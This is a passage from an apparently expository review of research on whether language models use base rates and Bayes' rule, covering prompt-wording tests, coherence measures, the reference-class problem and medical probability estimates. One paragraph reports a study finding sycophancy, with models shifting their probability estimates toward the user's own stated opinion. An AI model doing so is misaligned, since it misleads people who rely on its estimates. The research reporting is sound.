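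Such a reader might doubt that the description was drawn at random, because people who write tests tend to pick telling examples. If someone picked Jason's description by hand, the 75 and the 25 would be weak evidence about him. But the prompt has the same wording in all three cases, and most of the models answered 75% and 25% when the description was uninformative. For this doubt to explain their answers, the models would have had to treat the description as a random draw when it was dull but not when it was vivid.

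Another possibility is that the models avoided extreme answers. Li and Rui made the descriptions as stereotyped as they could, which pushes some of the correct answers towards 0 or 100%. If GPT-4o's 74% was right for the lower base rate, the correct answer for the higher one was 96%. A model that used Bayes' rule but never went much above 78% would produce nearly the same figures as one that ignored the base rate. To explain the whole table this way, each model would need a ceiling just above the answer it gave with 25 computer scientists, ranging from 76% for Claude to 89% for Gemini. That seems like too much of a coincidence, but a milder description would have settled the question. With a likelihood ratio of 2, for example, the correct answers are 86% and 40%, which a model that avoids extremes could still give.

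The models may also have understood the question differently. The prompt ends by asking the model to "indicate your probability" that Jason is a computer scientist, which could be read as a request for an impression of how well he fits. The best evidence for this reading comes from changing "indicate" to "compute", which Li and Rui tried only with GPT-4o. For the coding enthusiast, its answers went from 78% and 74% to 95% and 67%, and the odds ratio rose from 1.25 to 9.98. For the humanities type, the ratio rose from 1.04 to 8.51. Asking for a "posterior probability" or simply a "posterior" worked about as well.

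The new answers imply a likelihood ratio of about 6 for the coding description, whichever base rate the prompt stated. So GPT-4o could weigh the evidence consistently without being given a likelihood ratio. It had failed to combine that ratio with the base rate, and the word "compute" led it to work through Bayes' rule step by step. Filbry and colleagues likewise found that written reasoning greatly improved updating when the prompt stated the likelihoods.

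The request for only a number at the end of the prompt can't be the whole reason GPT-4o skipped the calculation. Li and Rui used similar answer formats in a separate test that stated every number. In one of its problems, 15% of a city's people are at least 185 cm tall, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says an attacker was that tall. The correct probability that the attacker was that tall is 41%, and five of the strongest models of the time gave this answer in 96% of attempts on average. They probably recognised this problem, but not the story about Jason, as an exercise in probability.

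Even if the models only misread the question, the people who use them still have a problem, because someone who wants to know how likely an applicant is to default on a loan won't normally ask for a "posterior". Li and Rui conjecture that preference training causes the bias. The two-prompt design doesn't depend on the cause, and could be used to audit any system that receives a base rate.

### When the model has to supply the base rate too

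Li and Rui's last test is modelled on the Tom W. experiment. It has a sketch of Adam, a quiet graduate student who loves animals, is curious about plants and enjoys puzzles. The models estimated how probable it was that Adam was studying each of three subjects, and in separate conversations they estimated what share of American graduate students took each subject and how similar Adam was to a typical student in it. When GPT-4o considered all three subjects together, it gave these averages:

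| Subject | Share of students | Probability for Adam | Similarity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural and veterinary science | 4% | 62% | 0.90 |
| Computer science | 13% | 24% | 0.58 |
| Business administration | 20% | 9% | 0.26 |

The probabilities followed the similarities closely. Across five models, the correlation between them ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, depending on the model and the type of correlation. The correlation between the probabilities and the base rates was strongly negative, from −0.84 to −0.95.

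These correlations are weaker evidence of base-rate neglect than they seem. They come from only three subjects, each of which the models judged several times in different combinations, and Li and Rui wrote the sketch to suit the rarest one. If the sketch were strong enough evidence, even a perfect Bayesian's answers could correlate negatively with the base rates. For 4% to become 62%, people like Adam would have to be 39 times as common in agricultural and veterinary science as in other subjects. That ratio seems too high for a sketch that mentions a love of animals and an interest in plants. A ratio of 10 would give 29%. GPT-4o's 62% is therefore probably an overestimate, but this conclusion depends on a judgment about the strength of the sketch, which the odds-ratio test did not require.

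Li and Rui tried to supply the missing numbers by asking the models how strong the evidence was. The resulting likelihood ratios were mostly close to 1, which would mean that the sketch was nearly worthless as evidence and that the probabilities should have stayed close to the base rates. But Li and Rui asked for the probability that "the personality sketch was about Adam" if he was enrolled in one subject, and then if he was enrolled in another. They should have asked how likely a student in each subject would be to fit the sketch.

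GPT-4o's answers are inconsistent as likelihoods. The overall probability of the sketch is the chance that a student takes a subject times the probability of the sketch for students who take it, plus the chance that a student doesn't take it times the probability of the sketch for those who don't. The total should be the same whichever subject we start from, but GPT-4o's answers give 74% for agricultural and veterinary science, 38% for computer science and 13% for business. It seems to have rated how well the sketch suited the subject in the question, even when asked about students of other subjects. This is also a kind of judgment by similarity, but such ratings can't show that the sketch was weak evidence.

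Changing the wording was also less effective here. Li and Rui tried four increasingly explicit prompts on GPT-4o. Asking it to compute a posterior, or even to use Bayes' rule, left its answers close to the similarity ratings. Only the last prompt, which told it to estimate the base rate and both likelihoods before combining them, produced a step-by-step calculation. The estimate for agricultural and veterinary science then fell from 62% to 39%. In these calculations, however, GPT-4o used base rates between 10% and 30% for that subject, well above the 2% to 4% it had given when asked separately.

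### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Jason or Adam tests on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. The closest study is *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), in which language models answered the lawyer-engineer problem while simulating individual people. The human comparison comes from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building such simulations, in which more than 2,000 people read about Jack, a careful man who likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles, and estimated the probability that he was an engineer. The table adds base-rate weights calculated from the average answers.

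| Respondent | 30 engineers in 100 | 70 engineers in 100 | Base-rate weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 68% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 70% | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 43% | 74% | 0.78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55% | 69% | 0.37 |

DeepSeek V3.1 has a perfect weight because it repeated the base rate. It apparently gave no weight to the description of Jack, which is the opposite of base-rate neglect but not obviously better, since Jack does sound more like an engineer than a lawyer. V4-Flash used both the base rate and the description.

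The most interesting result is for gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that gave the base rate a weight of 1.000 in Jhang's experiment but only about as much weight as people do when it had a character sketch to interpret. One explanation is that the model neglects base rates when it has to judge the evidence. Another is that it was simulating people, and a good simulation would include their mistakes. Running the same problem without the simulated people would show which explanation is right, and would cost very little.

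### Checking answers against a model's own probabilities

Researchers can also ask the model for the missing numbers, as Filbry and colleagues did for 20 Questions. If the model's prior and likelihoods imply a posterior of 43% but its answer is 60%, its probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they contradict each other. Researchers can establish this without knowing the true figures, but the 17-point gap doesn't show whether the model gave the wrong weight to the prior or to the evidence.

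*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured such gaps on questions about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and what different cultures consider acceptable. When the models gave direct estimates, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared gap) was 0.20 for GPT-4o mini, 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for the small Mistral 7B. These typical gaps of 20 points or more are far larger than the errors of a few thousandths of a point that Jhang found in newer models when every number was stated. Part of the difference must come from the age and size of the models.

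*BASIL* mainly studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Because an opinion can be legitimate evidence, Atwell and colleagues compared prompts in which the user held a belief with prompts in which another named person held it. The user's opinion raised GPT-4o mini's log-odds by 0.40, enough to turn 50% into 60%, but 0.32 of this rise also appeared when the belief was someone else's. For Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, the rise was 1.16, enough to turn 50% into 76%, and almost all of it was specific to the user.

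Sycophancy sometimes made the models look more Bayesian, because a coherence score can improve when two mistakes cancel out. An opinion that pushed GPT-4o mini's answer up added 0.10 to the error when the answer was already higher than the model's own numbers implied, and removed 0.10 when the answer was too low. The overall change in error was close to zero.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, took probabilities from the model's predictions of the next words instead of asking for them. For example, they compared how probable "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" were after "My favourite author is", with and without an earlier sentence expressing a preference for "social observers". The observed update is the change in the log-odds between the two authors. The expected update is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which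 is how many times more probable the model finds the sentence about social observers after one author's name than after the other's. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected updates, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and preceding conversation.

It rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. None of the models had yet been trained to follow instructions, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters. The results may not carry over to the much larger models that people use.

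Because the coefficient is a correlation, it measures whether updates are proportional to the evidence, not whether they are large enough. A model that always updated a tenth as much as it should would score a perfect 1. In the model sizes that Imran and colleagues tabulate, the observed updates were only 30% to 48% as large as expected, judging by the slope of the fitted line. They don't know why, but suspect it is related to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the names.

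The coefficient also detects base-rate neglect poorly. If a model weighed evidence perfectly but gave no weight to its priors, its observed update would be the expected update minus the prior log-odds. If the priors varied as much as the likelihood ratios and were unrelated to them, the coefficient would be 0.71, close to the best scores in the study. The slope would still be 1, so total neglect on its own doesn't fit the results, but partial neglect could easily be present. Fitting an equation with a separate term for the prior, like the one for the base-rate weight, would have tested for it with the same data.

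*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to games in which players learn about each other over many rounds. Beliefs inferred from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B moved by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little in later ones. Updating too little is conservatism, as in Edwards's poker-chip experiment, not base-rate neglect.

Comparing a model's answer with its own numbers is also uninformative when those numbers make the prior irrelevant. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, learned that one of them had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. Their answers were close to those implied by their own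 priors and likelihoods. But in at least 99% of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%, so the likelihood ratio was infinite and the posterior had to be 100% whatever the prior was. The close match is therefore no evidence that the models used their priors.

The order of the questions mattered a good deal in that study. When Claude gave its likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were exactly 100%. It had already written that nurses never perform surgery, and 100% follows from that. When it gave its likelihoods last, the median posterior was 95%, which leaves some room for doubt and is arguably the better answer.

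The probability a model states on request may not be the one it acts on. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares single stated probabilities with beliefs inferred from many responses to the same case. For the best models, the single stated probability accounted for over 90% of what the inferred belief could predict about their other responses. For weak models, it was a much worse predictor. A small model's stated probabilities may therefore be incoherent partly because it reports its beliefs badly.

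### Coherent answers can be wrong

Suppose that the sketch of Adam is ten times as probable for students of agricultural and veterinary science as for others. A model that starts from a base rate of 4% and applies Bayes' rule arrives at 29%, while one that starts from 20% arrives at 71%. Both are coherent, and neither neglects its own base rate, but they can't both be right about how often people like Adam study the subject. Tests of coherence can't show which, if either, is right, because they take the prior from the model. Atwell and colleagues say that a model doesn't need to be well calibrated for their purposes.

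Incoherent answers can even be more accurate than coherent ones. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Its measure, the information processing gap, is how far the model's update deviates from the Bayesian one. Filbry and colleagues describe it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's posterior and the posterior that follows from its own priors and likelihoods, over four fixed hypotheses. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian updates. Others seemed to follow a heuristic the model had learned, and these updates often led to better performance on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

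Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. Forcing a model to follow Bayes' rule is an improvement only if its inputs are reasonably good. For example, suppose a model gives a symptom a likelihood ratio of 10 when the true ratio is about 3. Applying Bayes' rule correctly would make the model overconfident. Giving the evidence half its proper weight on the log scale would reduce the 10 to 3.2, which is almost right. Underweighting a base rate could help in the same way if the model's base rate is far more extreme than the true one.

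Work on the newest models separates coherence from accuracy more directly. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) gave seven models short sets of records, such as an inspection log for a machine with three possible faults. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of some event, the probability of each fault, and the probability of the event given each fault. By the law of total probability, the first estimate should equal the total you get by multiplying each fault's probability by the probability of the event given that fault, then adding the results. Many problems had two versions, one with numbers and one with only words, such as "usually" or "most sources are careful".

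The two best models were highly coherent. The average gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers and the ones implied by its other estimates was 0.08 in log-odds, or 1.5 percentage points, and for Claude Opus 5.5 it was 0.12, or 1.9 points. Verbal descriptions caused little incoherence by themselves, since six of the seven models had gaps of only 0.04 to 0.11 on the wordy version of the fault problems. The gaps grew when the event depended on a chain of several claims, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. These results are good evidence that a leading model can turn words into coherent probabilities. They don't rule out base-rate neglect, because a model that gave too little weight to "most sources are careful" in all its answers would still be coherent.

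Potash generated the problems from known probabilities, so it could also check the answers against the truth. GPT-6.1's average error was 0.34 in log-odds, about four times its average incoherence, and Opus's was 0.38. Some of this error was unavoidable, because nobody can recover an exact probability from the word "usually". In every model, larger incoherence went with larger error, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Large incoherence is therefore a useful warning of error when the truth is unknown, but small incoherence is only weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

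When DeepSeek V4-Pro gave incoherent answers, its largest errors were in how probable it thought each hidden state was, not in what it expected to follow from each. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found much the same in a simpler setting, where models read a series of flips of a biased coin and predicted more. The models broadly followed Bayes' rule when updating, and their errors came mainly from starting with the wrong prior.

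## Choosing a reference class and recalling its frequency

When a prompt states the base rate, someone has already decided which group the case belongs to and found out how often the outcome occurs there. Otherwise the model has to do both. It can make a mistake at either step and still apply Bayes' rule correctly to the resulting number.

### One case, many groups

Suppose an insurer wants to know the probability that a woman called Alice will die within a year. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, point out that nobody can measure this directly, because Alice will die only once. The insurer can only count deaths among people like her, but her age, blood pressure, weight and job each define a group with its own death rate, and so does every combination of them. A group that matched her in every respect would contain only Alice. Philosophers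 have discussed this reference-class problem since John Venn raised it in 1866.

Different reference classes can give very different probabilities for the same person. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Ten of the spectators are former boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The probability that he got in without paying is 99% if we go by all the spectators, 33% by the Canadians and 10% by the scouts.

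These particular figures happen to show that Alfred paid. If he hadn't, the nine scouts and two Canadians who did pay would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. With twelve payers, we couldn't tell whether he had. The accident is useful because the counts together give an answer that none of the three percentages gives by itself.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem, not just those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief can assign Alfred any probability without mentioning a group, but if they want a reason to believe 10% rather than 99%, they still have to choose between the records. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that calling a probability a degree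 of belief leaves open which facts should constrain it.

### Rules for choosing a class

The best-known rule comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who recommended using the narrowest class with adequate statistics. *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 2013) illustrates it with a New York Mets home game in which Dwight Gooden will pitch and Keith Hernandez will bat. If there are records for home games and for home games that Gooden pitched, but none involving Hernandez, the rule selects the home games that Gooden pitched.

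Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1996), in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, find the rule convincing in simple cases but object that adequate statistics are hard to define. The rule also doesn't determine which class to use when neither lies inside the other, as with the scouts and the Canadians.

Henry Kyburg, another philosopher, dealt with part of this problem by giving each class a range instead of a single figure. As Loui explains it, Kyburg's system uses the narrower class unless its range contains the broader class's range and is therefore only vaguer. Suppose the Mets win between 30% and 50% of home games, but nothing is known about home games with both Gooden and Hernandez, so the range for those games is 0% to 100%. The system would then use the broader class, all home games. If the ranges were 10% to 60% for the narrower class and 40% to 80% for the broader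 one, neither range would contain the other, so they would conflict and the system would use the narrower class. When two classes have conflicting ranges and neither class is a subset of the other, Kyburg used neither and looked for a third, which usually supports only a weaker conclusion.

Bacchus and colleagues treat every possible state of the world that fits the available information as equally likely and calculate the share in which the statement is true, so they don't have to choose a reference class. This method gives the right answer when applied to the exact counts at the rodeo, because Alfred paid in every arrangement that fits those counts.

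The problem also becomes easier when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two hospitals have statistical models that disagree about which patients will soon be readmitted. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein group the patients to whom one model gives a much higher risk than the other into a new reference class. If there are enough of them, the hospitals can count how many return. The models predict different average risks for this group, so the count will show that at least one is wrong. The hospitals correct that model's predictions for the group and repeat the comparison. Each correction reduces the model's squared error, so the two models soon agree about nearly everyone. They may still differ on a few patients, and the procedure doesn't reveal any individual's true probability.

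*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) holds that a probability exists only relative to some method of simplifying a case and making a prediction from it. Different doctors may put the same patient in different categories and so arrive at different probabilities. These numbers are useful because, over a relevant set of cases, they add up to the number of events that happen. This seems the right standard for language models too. We can rarely prove that a single answer rests on the wrong reference class, but a few hundred answers can show that a model chooses its classes poorly.

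### Combining a narrow class with a broad one

A narrow class is more relevant to the case, but a broad one usually has more data. Suppose engineers have closed a suspension bridge because its cables are cracked, and the council wants to know the chance that it will stay shut for more than a year. Of eight earlier closures for cracked cables, three lasted that long, or 38%. Among bridge closures of all kinds, the rate is 4%. A sample of eight is so small that it is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. The 4% is precise, but most of those bridges had less serious problems.

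The council doesn't have to choose. It can pool the two by treating the broad rate as if it were a certain number of extra cases. If it gives the broad rate the weight of 20 cases, 4% of 20 is 0.8 long closures, and the combined estimate is

(3 + 0.8) / (8 + 20) = 3.8/28 ≈ 14%

The weight of 20 reflects how similar the narrow classes inside the broad one are to each other, not the number of closures in the broad class, which could be thousands. The formula follows from assuming that the narrow classes' rates have a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. With a weight of 20, the rates typically differ from 4% by about 4 percentage points (one standard deviation). If they differ by about 8 points, the weight should be 5, and the estimate rises to 25%. A weight of 100 would lower it to 6.5%. The weight matters less when there are more precedents. With 30 long closures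 out of 80, a weight of 20 would give 31%.

The answer still depends on a judgment, but people can check that judgment by looking at how much the rates vary between other types of closure.

Someone who gets the broad rate from a language model should also allow for recall errors. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to estimate real-world quantities and express their uncertainty, found that the priors of six leading models were about as informative as five samples from the real data. If a model of that generation had supplied the 4%, a weight of 5 might be too high, because the broad class also matches the bridge imperfectly.

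### Bending the class to suit a conclusion

A council that wants to calm people can cite the 4%, and a campaigner for a new bridge can cite the 38%. Either could also narrow the class further. Suppose all three long closures involved bridges more than 80 years old, and the other five bridges were newer. The rate is then three out of three for old suspension bridges with cracked cables and none out of five for newer ones. Each of these classes sounds reasonable, and with enough attributes to choose from, a person can nearly always find a small class that gives the figure they want. The best protection against this is to choose the class before looking at its rate, or to report the rates of several classes.

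This can happen without any intention to mislead, since a person who already has an impression of the case will easily think of groups that fit that impression. Roth and Tolbert recount that a white woman at the Cosmos Club in Washington handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so his race was some evidence that he was an attendant. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and she would have reached the right answer if she had used a class based on clothing.

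A narrow class can also lead to double counting. The 38% already reflects the cracked cables. If the council starts from 38% and then applies a likelihood ratio of 3 because cracked cables are serious, it arrives at 64%. A base-rate weight of 1 would not rule out this mistake.

### Three different failures

A model that answers 45% to the mammogram problem may have used a mistaken base rate of 9%, or it may have given the correct base rate of 1% half its proper weight. Only the second error is base-rate neglect. If the problem leaves out the base rate, the model can arrive at 9% in two ways. It may have chosen a poor reference class, such as women who see a doctor about a lump, of whom, say, 9% have cancer. Or it may have chosen the right class, women at a screening clinic, but recalled the wrong cancer rate for them.

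The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Telling the model which group to consider corrects a poor choice of class, and looking up the figure corrects faulty recall. Neither would help a model that gives the right figure too little weight, but having it write out the calculation might. Researchers can separate the failures by asking the model which group it is using and how common the outcome is in that group, then supplying the correct figure in a new conversation. If the error disappears, the model could use a base rate but didn't have the right one.

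### Which classes do models choose?

Nobody appears to have published a test of which reference classes language models choose, or whether their choices are better than people's. Designers of forecasting systems mostly assume that models can choose well. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for training and testing forecasting agents, tells the agent to establish the base rate for "the relevant reference class" and start from it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a "Multiple reference classes" prompt with instructions to use several classes and weight them by how informative they are.

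The nearest substitute may be choosing a medical calculator. Many of these calculators estimate a patient's risk from a few facts, using the records of a particular kind of patient, so choosing one resembles choosing a reference class. *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,009 multiple-choice questions about 35 calculators. On 100 of the questions, the best model (OpenAI's o1, from 2024) got 66% right, and two people averaged 79.5%. The best models' mistakes came much more often from misunderstanding the question than from not knowing the calculators. Because the questions were multiple-choice, the models also didn't have to think of the options themselves, which could be the harder part.

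Sorting patients into classes that a guideline defines is easier. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, five of eleven models matched or beat the pooled performance of eight clinicians when sorting patients into three classes of cardiovascular risk. That standard was not very demanding, since the clinicians' individual agreement with the correct classes ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Several models also placed patients two classes away from the correct one, which no clinician did.

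A newer study suggests that a model can reproduce a rule for sorting patients and still sort them badly. *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a rule for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The score gives points for findings such as a fast heart rate or a previous clot, then puts the patient in a low, intermediate or high category. Heston and Hwang listed the findings without naming the score and asked the model how much weight each should have. It gave the published points exactly all 20 times.

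They then described all 384 possible combinations of findings as patients and asked the model for a one-word category. When they marked each finding as present or absent, the model's category matched the score's for only 42% of patients. When they listed only the findings that were present and said the rest were absent, the match rose to 63%. The model put 24% of the high-probability patients in the low category with the first wording, compared with 1% with the second.

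The model's answers didn't have to match the score, because Heston and Hwang never told it to use one, and the patients were invented, so nobody can check which was right. But two descriptions of the same patient shouldn't lead to such different answers. The model was also inconsistent in 2% to 3% of comparisons, giving a patient with additional risk factors a lower category. The request for a single word may have caused some of these problems, but it can't explain all of them. Some answers went beyond one word and included a calculated total for a Geneva score. The total was correct 92% of the time with the shorter list but only 53% of the time when the description included the absent findings.

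### GPT-4 and 553 clinicians

Medicine is the best place to study recall, because doctors need to know how likely a disease is before they order a test, and their estimates can be compared with research. This pre-test probability is a prior only with respect to the test, since it already combines a base rate with evidence from the patient's age and symptoms.

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021). The respondents read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The pneumonia case described a 35-year-old smoker who had had a cough, fever and worsening breathlessness for five days. The researchers used published studies to set a reference range for each answer,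 and an expert panel agreed on the ranges. A fifth question gave all the numbers needed to calculate the answer.

Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, put the same cases to GPT-4, 100 times each. These are the median answers:

| Case | Before test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians | After positive test: reference | GPT-4 | Clinicians |
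|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 1–4% | 3% | 10% | 2–11% | 69% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% | 0–8% | 90% | 80% |

GPT-4's estimates before testing had a smaller average error than the clinicians' in all four cases, partly because they varied less. That is how it could do better on the urinary case despite a worse median. The fifth question was about a disease that affects one person in 1,000, and the correct probability after a positive test was 2%. GPT-4's answer was 2%, while the median clinician's was 95%. So GPT-4 could already use a stated base rate in a simple problem in 2023.

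GPT-4's mistakes on the other cases seem to be several different kinds of failure. The man in the urinary case has foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, and Morgan and colleagues describe his condition as bacteria without symptoms, not an infection. Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 accepted the question's suggestion that he had an infection, which would mean it put him in the wrong reference class.

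GPT-4 may have recalled its breast cancer answers from the textbook mammogram problem. Its estimates of 1% before the test and 8% after it are almost exactly the figures in that problem. The 1% is several times too high for the woman in the case, who is 45 and has no symptoms or particular risk factors. If GPT-4 was recalling the textbook problem, its base rate was for a fictional population, and its 8% just happened to fall within the real range.

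The likelihood ratio implied by an answer is the odds after a positive test divided by the odds before it. Morgan and colleagues calculated this ratio for each clinician and reported the medians. The figures for GPT-4 below are rougher because they come from its median answers.

| Positive test | Likelihood ratio in published studies | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray for pneumonia | 2.6 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
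| Mammogram for breast cancer | 13–33 | 44 | 9 |
| Exercise stress test for cardiac ischaemia | 2.0–2.7 | 21 | 72 |
| Urine culture for infection | 9 | 9 | 26 |

The ischaemia case is the most interesting one for base-rate neglect, because GPT-4 started from a good prior of 3%. With the published likelihood ratio, it should have ended at 6% to 8%. Its 69% is almost exactly what someone would get by reading the test correctly and ignoring the base rate, which gives 67% to 73%. But the same neglect would give about 35% after a negative test, and GPT-4's median there was 5%. Neglect alone therefore can't explain both answers. GPT-4 may have treated a positive stress test as close to proof, or repeated the share of cases the test detects. (The 5% is wrong too, because a negative result should not have raised the probability from 3%.)

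A year later, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the cases to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). Its probabilities were similar to GPT-4's, except that it came closer to the reference range on the stress test. But on 70 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview found the exact or a very close diagnosis 89% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4. Better diagnosis evidently didn't lead to much better probabilities. Both models are now old, and there don't seem to be results for 2026 models on these cases.

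### Probabilities from hospital records

In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) converted the age, vital signs and laboratory results in 660 real hospital patients' records into text. They then had two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, estimate each patient's chance of sepsis, arrhythmia and congestive heart failure. They obtained estimates in two ways, by asking for a percentage and by asking a yes-or-no question and taking the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, relative to "no".

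On average, neither method ranked patients better than chance: a patient with the disease got a higher probability than a patient without it only about half the time. The next-word probabilities were always between 32% and 34%, whatever the patient or the disease, although 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% had arrhythmia and 11% had heart failure. These probabilities therefore reflected neither the base rates nor the individual records.

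Gao and colleagues conclude that next-word probabilities are not pre-test probabilities, which seems right for these models. It is less clear that the study tests knowledge of prevalence, because even someone with perfect knowledge of medicine would not know that 43% of this group had sepsis. The conventional statistical model that did much better was trained on patients from the same hospital, so its training data reflected the local base rates. The language models' failure to rank patients doesn't depend on base rates, because changing the base rate adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds and leaves the ranking unchanged. That failure shows that the models couldn't interpret the laboratory results in this form.

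### Recalling the rates of whole populations

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) come closer to a pure test of recall in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about groups of people, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The models had no individual case to judge or test result to interpret. Hobor and colleagues calculated the exact figures from raw data, so most don't appear in publications and the models had to reconstruct them from what they knew.

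The best models were fairly accurate. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Opus 4.5 and 21% for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning effort, but around 90% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning didn't consistently improve accuracy, since calculation can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. It helped a great deal on the problems where every number was given.

All the models were very overconfident in their estimates. The ranges they gave were supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings.

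On questions from a large American health survey, the models also guessed too low, with a median estimate of 18% when the median true figure was 40%. An error that large makes the final probability wrong even if the rest of the calculation is correct. With a likelihood ratio of 8, a base rate of 40% gives a posterior probability of 84%, while a base rate of 18% gives 64%.

Hobor and colleagues report that the models beat a fixed guess of 50% on 97.5% of questions about conditions that affect fewer than 20% of people, but on only 58% of questions about conditions that affect more than half. The first figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if the true rate is 10%, any guess below 50% is closer than 50% is. A model that gave low figures for every condition would produce much the same contrast. It would also appear to neglect base rates if researchers compared its later answers with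 the true rates.

In a small trial, looking up the figure on the web mostly didn't help. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, but the difference could easily have been chance. Errors may have risen because the searches found published figures for slightly different groups, which would be the reference-class problem again. The trial had only 25 questions from each data source, and newer models may search better.

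The base rate a model recalls can also depend on the prompt. Li and Rui found that GPT-4o used much higher base rates in its calculations than it had given when asked directly.

### Why diagnostic quizzes don't test prevalence

Models do very well on published medical cases, but this doesn't show that they know how common diseases are, because editors choose instructive cases, and those are often rare. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, notes that the number of published case reports on a disease doesn't reflect how common it is among patients.

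Suppose a common disease affects 1,000 times as many people as a rare one, and a patient's symptoms are 10 times as probable with the rare one. In an ordinary clinic, the patient is 100 times as likely to have the common disease. In a quiz that features the two diseases equally often, the rare one is 10 times as likely. A model that ignored prevalence would pick the rare disease both times, which is the better answer only in the quiz. A model can therefore score well on such quiz cases while ignoring base rates completely, and the scoring may even reward it for doing so.

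Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, showed that the assumed setting affects diagnostic accuracy. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the text of 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology* and asked for a main diagnosis and two alternatives. The correct diagnosis was among the three in 64.9% of cases. This rose to 70.2% when the prompt explained that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases were more likely, and fell to 59.9% when it described a patient visiting a primary care clinic.

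The lower score arguably reflects good behaviour. Common diseases should rank higher in a primary care clinic, and the model lost points for moving them up because the cases came from a quiz. The experiment shows that the model moved in the right direction, but not whether it moved far enough, because neither prompt gave a number from which to calculate a base-rate weight. The clinic prompt also told the model that it was a primary care physician, so the model may have been imitating a less specialised doctor as well as adjusting its priors.

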